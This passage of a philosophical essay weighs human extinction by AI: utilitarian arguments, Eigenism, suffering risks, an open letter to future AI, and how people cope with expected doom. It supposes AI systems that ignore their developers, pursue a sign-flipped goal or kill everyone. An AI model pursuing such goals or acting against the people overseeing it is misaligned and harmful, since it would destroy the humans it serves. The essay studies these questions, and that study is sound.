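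There is little evidence that many people in the industry think this way. AI Frontiers cites an estimate by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior, and that about 5 percent accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Both figures are his impressions. The essay also lists marriages and a shared house that connect leading figures at AI companies with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, but it concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction.

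Utilitarians can also reply that an AI that killed everyone would be unlikely to create a happy universe. A system that ignored its developers' intentions would probably also be indifferent to the well-being of machines. Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that present methods will produce "an alien mechanical mind" with strange purposes of its own. People who want a galaxy full of blissful AI systems therefore need developers to learn how to control AI's goals, as do people who want humanity to survive.

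Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, an empty one 0 and a suffering-filled one −100. If an AI that killed everyone had a 10 percent chance of producing the flourishing future and a 5 percent chance of producing the suffering-filled one, the expected value would be 10 − 5 = 5. If people survived and developed AI carefully, the chances might be 50 and 5 percent, for an expected value of 45. On these invented numbers, even a utilitarian who did not care which species was happy should want people to survive.

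A utilitarian would also give up very little by keeping people alive. If humans used only 0.01 percent of all resources, a shared future would be worth at least 99.99 percent as much as one without them. If the chance of a good future without people were 50 percent, a utilitarian should favor human survival as long as it raised that chance to just over 50.005 percent. People might well make that much difference, for example by noticing that supposedly happy machines felt nothing. Extinction is also irreversible, so a utilitarian who is unsure whether AI is conscious has reason to wait.

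These replies all depend on facts that could turn out otherwise. A total utilitarian who became certain that AI systems would flourish more without people would have to favour replacement, which supports Hendrycks's philosophical point. One defender of impartiality answers that slave owners disliked its conclusions too. Disliking a conclusion doesn't prove it false, but abolition freed people who were being wronged, while forced replacement would kill eight billion people who had done nothing to deserve it. Someone who wants to rule that out on principle must appeal to something besides the sum of well-being, such as a right not to be killed.

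Hendrycks recommends *Eigenism*, the view that people should give more weight to the well-being of those they are more closely connected to. This would favour humans over unfamiliar machines. Critics object that it might also favour one's own nation or race. One critic says that a table in the paper on Eigenism gives the family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

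In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres accuses a much larger group of wanting humanity to disappear. Torres argues that the AI safety field's traditional aims are broadly "pro-extinctionist" because its founders hoped that safe AI would let digital posthumans settle the universe. But a future in which each person can choose to become posthuman or stay human would leave both humans and their descendants alive. Torres's charge is more convincing against plans in which posthumans would crowd everyone else out.

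### Suffering after people are gone

Someone who is certain of extinction and sees no value in AI successors could still want to prevent a future full of suffering. People who study the long-term future call the risk of suffering on a vast scale *s-risk*. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, the researcher Brian Tomasik worries about suffering in digital minds, and the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues against creating AI that can suffer.

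Suppose two AI systems would both kill everyone within a year. One would fill the galaxy with unconscious machinery. The other would run trillions of minds in constant pain because pain made them work faster. If a programmer could only choose which system came first, her choice would save no lives, but it would still matter. Philosophers who disagree about whether we have reason to create happy people should mostly agree that it matters, since Narveson, Frick and Benatar all think we have strong reason not to create miserable ones.

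Efforts to save people could conflict with efforts to prevent suffering. An AI with no interest in minds might create none, but one with a slightly distorted interest in them might create many and treat them badly. In an extreme case, an AI could understand human values perfectly but have a sign error in its goal, so that it pursued whatever people hate most. Someone who cared only about preventing suffering might therefore prefer an indifferent AI to one that was almost right. Someone who also wants people to survive has to weigh the risk of such suffering against the chance that an AI with even an imperfect concern for people would save them.

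Wild animals might also outlive us. Someone who loves nature would hope strongly that an AI leaves forests and oceans alone, while someone who thinks the lives of most wild animals contain more pain than pleasure would hope just as strongly that it doesn't.

A few people have tried to influence a future AI by writing to it. Chakrabarti (2025) revised an open letter that asks advanced AI to spare humanity and the living world, in the hope that developers' systems will read it during training. Haggstrom and Yampolskiy were among the authors of the 2023 original, so even someone who puts doom at 99.99 percent has thought such a letter worth writing. It gives reasons that might appeal to a mind with no affection for people:

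- It can kill people later if it spares them now, but bringing them back would be costly.
- It may meet aliens who judge it by how it treated its makers.
- It may be in a simulation that its designers built to test it.
- It may one day create other minds, and would want them to follow a norm of sparing their creators.

The letter also asks any AI that wants to exterminate people, despite thinking it shares their values, to check its computation for a flipped sign. Chakrabarti says the project is probably quixotic. But if a week's work had a one-in-a-billion chance of persuading an AI to spare everyone, it would save about eight lives on average. No evidence supports the one-in-a-billion figure, and a letter could in principle do harm, but people often work much harder to save fewer lives.

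### When nobody can change the outcome

Caring about the future includes several attitudes, which make sense under different conditions. A sceptic who overlooks these differences might say that all caring becomes irrational if extinction is coming and nothing can alter its date, its manner or what follows, because caring can then no longer achieve anything.

| Attitude | Does it require some chance of a good outcome? | Does it require any influence over the outcome? |
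|---|---|---|
| Trying to bring it about | Yes | Yes |
| Hoping for it | Yes | No |
| Grieving for its loss | No | No |

A man whose wife is having surgery on another continent cannot help the surgeon, but it makes sense for him to hope. If she dies, his grief will not bring her back, but that does not make his grief a mistake. Similarly, Anna could hope that the AI that survives humanity will be happy, or that life is flourishing around some distant star, even though she cannot affect either. If she were certain that no good could come after humanity, she could no longer hope for it, but she could still mourn.

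How long she should dwell on such things is a practical question. Grieving throughout her last ten years would make them worse and save no one. She may have good reason to spend most evenings with her friends instead, much as Wolf and Timmerman recommend to the last generation. She can do so without deciding that the loss does not matter.

People's expectations also affect what they grieve for. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* compares the prospect of AI doom to a terminal diagnosis received just after researchers announce a way to live for thousands of years. Its author had believed that people now alive might live for millennia, and in a speech at his wedding he looked forward to that future. Someone who never expected to reach a hundred would probably feel the loss less, even if AI had destroyed the same chance of a longer life.

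Journalists often ask Yudkowsky how he copes with the end of the world. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, he says he sometimes answers that he remembers it's "not about me". He compares himself to a sentence about snow, which is made of words but is about snow. In the same way, he is made of his own thoughts and feelings, but he cares about humanity and the galaxies. Bob's talk of warm feelings confuses what a person is made of with what that person cares about. Yudkowsky's answer also explains how someone could care deeply about extinction without constant distress.

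One commenter found the advice to avoid melodrama incomplete, because it doesn't tell someone whose sense of meaning rests on leaving a mark on the world what to do if no world will outlast them. The reply was to start from a minimal plan, "Stay still, die quietly", and replace it with anything better. That doesn't much help a composer who writes for posterity. She would do better to look for work whose value doesn't depend on future generations, such as playing for living listeners.

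It is harder to establish what people who expect AI doom actually do. The accounts here describe different reactions, and because they come from people who chose to write about the subject, they cannot show how common any reaction is. The alignment researcher whom Ladish mentions had lost some motivation, while Yudkowsky eased off but went on campaigning. In the comments on *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, a teacher at Smith College who covers reasons for pessimism about AI says his students ask why he doesn't devote himself to having fun. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* describes sometimes feeling a sharper appreciation of the world when thinking about how soon the end might come, but also an intention to "carry on as normal".

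Saving and having children would be more revealing, because both require sacrifice and involve thinking decades ahead. A moderate P(doom) should change them less than one might expect. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent per decade, a woman of forty who is saving for her seventies still has a 73 percent chance (0.9³) that AI will not have killed everyone by then, so she has most of her usual reason to save. If she put that chance at only 5 percent, she could sensibly spend much more now. At the same 10 percent risk per decade, a child born today would have about an 83 percent chance of reaching eighteen without an AI extinction.

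Even good data on these choices would be hard to interpret. Someone who stops paying into a pension because of AI may expect to be dead, or may expect AI to make everyone rich. A couple may put off having a child because they fear extinction or because they fear losing their jobs to AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and ask what they expect as well as what they do.
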